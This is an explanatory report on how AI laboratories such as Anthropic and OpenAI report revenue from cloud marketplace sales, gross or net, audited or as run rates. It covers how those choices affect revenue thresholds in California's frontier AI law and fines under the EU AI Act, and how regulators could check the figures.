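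AI laboratories account differently for sales made through cloud companies. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud marketplaces as revenue and records the cloud companies' share as an expense. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and counts only its own share, about 20 cents per dollar. US accounting rules allow both approaches. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's public prospectus reports its cloud marketplace sales gross.

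Whether Anthropic deducts its sales partners' fees has a growing effect on its total revenue. In 2025 it sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google and paid them roughly $351 million in fees, according to Reuters' analysis. Deducting the fees would have reduced its revenue by 8%, from about $4.59 billion to $4.23 billion. In the first half of 2026, its fees to cloud companies and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier. Deducting those fees would have reduced revenue by at least 17%.

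Net reporting would reduce Anthropic's revenue from cloud sales only by the fees, which were about 16 cents per dollar in 2025. Futurum's comparison could suggest that it would remove 80% of those sales. The two laboratories differ both in how much of the customer's money they receive and in how they report it.

A monitor should ask for both figures and a list of the fees that explain the difference. If a levy depends on revenue, the contract should base it on what the final customer pays. Otherwise the laboratory could reduce the levy by rewriting its agreement with a cloud company to make itself the agent, even though customers pay the same amount.

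### Audited figures and run rates

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026 and listed its shares in November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. The annual figures should therefore be audited, while the 2026 figures probably aren't. The SEC doesn't vouch for either, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

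OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company filed a confidential one in June 2026, and PYMNTS reports that it now hopes to go public in 2027. Some of its audited accounts have leaked and show revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), and the Financial Times independently verified the documents. Outsiders still can't read the full notes that explain how OpenAI counted its sales.

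Laboratories and journalists often quote an annualised run rate instead, which multiplies a recent month's or quarter's revenue to cover a year. For a fast-growing company, this figure is much higher than the revenue it has earned.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.585 billion | Annual revenue from the prospectus |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Nine months' revenue, probably unaudited |
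| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | About $46 billion a year | Run rate: one quarter's revenue times four |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Annual revenue from leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Quarterly revenue from an investor presentation |

The $46 billion was more than twice the $19.7 billion that Anthropic earned in the twelve months to June 2026. Sacra, a research firm, similarly estimates a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025, almost double that year's revenue. Anthropic left the run-rate figure blank in its first public prospectus, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. A run rate can help a monitor notice that a company is growing, but the monitor shouldn't treat the difference between the run rate and reported revenue as missing sales.

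### Revenue thresholds and fines in AI laws

California, New York and Illinois use revenue to decide which AI developers have certain duties. California's law on frontier AI places its strictest duties on developers of the largest models if they and their affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

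California's definition of a large developer uses the previous year's revenue, so the law responds slowly to growth. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $1,163 million in the first half of 2025, but it would not have met the definition until 2026. A test based on run rate would have identified it sooner, but a single good month could then bring a much smaller company under the law.

Whether a company is above or below a revenue threshold can depend on whether it reports gross or net revenue. Suppose a laboratory sells $300 million of access directly, while customers spend another $400 million on its models through a cloud company that passes 20% of that to the laboratory. The laboratory's revenue is $700 million if it reports gross and $380 million if it reports net. California's law refers to gross revenue without defining it, so a regulator might have to decide whether customers'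 payments to the cloud company count as the laboratory's revenue.

Showing that a company is above a threshold is much easier than showing that it has reported all its revenue. If cloud marketplaces confirm $300 million of the laboratory's revenue and direct customers confirm another $210 million, it has passed $500 million whatever else is missing. To show that a company is below the threshold, the monitor has to rule out hidden sales large enough to put it above. Anthropic and OpenAI are so far above $500 million that small omissions don't change the result. The difficult cases are private companies near the threshold that publish no accounts.

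The EU's AI Act bases maximum fines partly on revenue. A company that provides general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For prohibited AI practices, the maximum is 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $138 million, and deducting the cloud companies' fees would lower that by about $11 million. But these are maximum fines, so a small error in turnover won't necessarily change what a company pays.

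### Revenue shares between laboratories and cloud companies

When a cloud company bills the customer, it becomes the reporting party. The laboratory has to trust the cloud company's count and needs someone to check that it has received its share of every sale. About $7.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies in the first half of 2026. If they had not reported 1% of their Claude sales, Anthropic would have missed about $80 million of gross revenue.

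The laboratory can make test purchases and ask large customers what they bought. It can also require a signed usage record for every request, even if the model runs on the cloud company's chips. An auditor working for both sides would need access to the cloud company's customer list, which a competitor like Anthropic probably shouldn't see.

Laboratories can also pay cloud companies a share of their revenue, as OpenAI has agreed to do with Microsoft. The amount depends heavily on the definition of revenue. If the laboratory with $700 million of gross sales owed a cloud company 20%, it would pay $140 million on gross revenue but only $76 million on net revenue.

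A laboratory and its cloud provider may buy so much from each other that neither contract shows the real price. According to leaked accounts from OpenAI, the company paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and received $303 million from it. Suppose a laboratory owes the state a 15% levy on its revenue. If its cloud provider pays $50 million less for access to the laboratory's models and charges $50 million less for computing, neither company loses anything, but the laboratory's revenue falls by $50 million and the state receives $7.5 million less. Every request would still appear in the usage log, and every payment would match its invoice. To find the missing revenue, the monitor would have to read both contracts and compare the prices with what unrelated customers pay.
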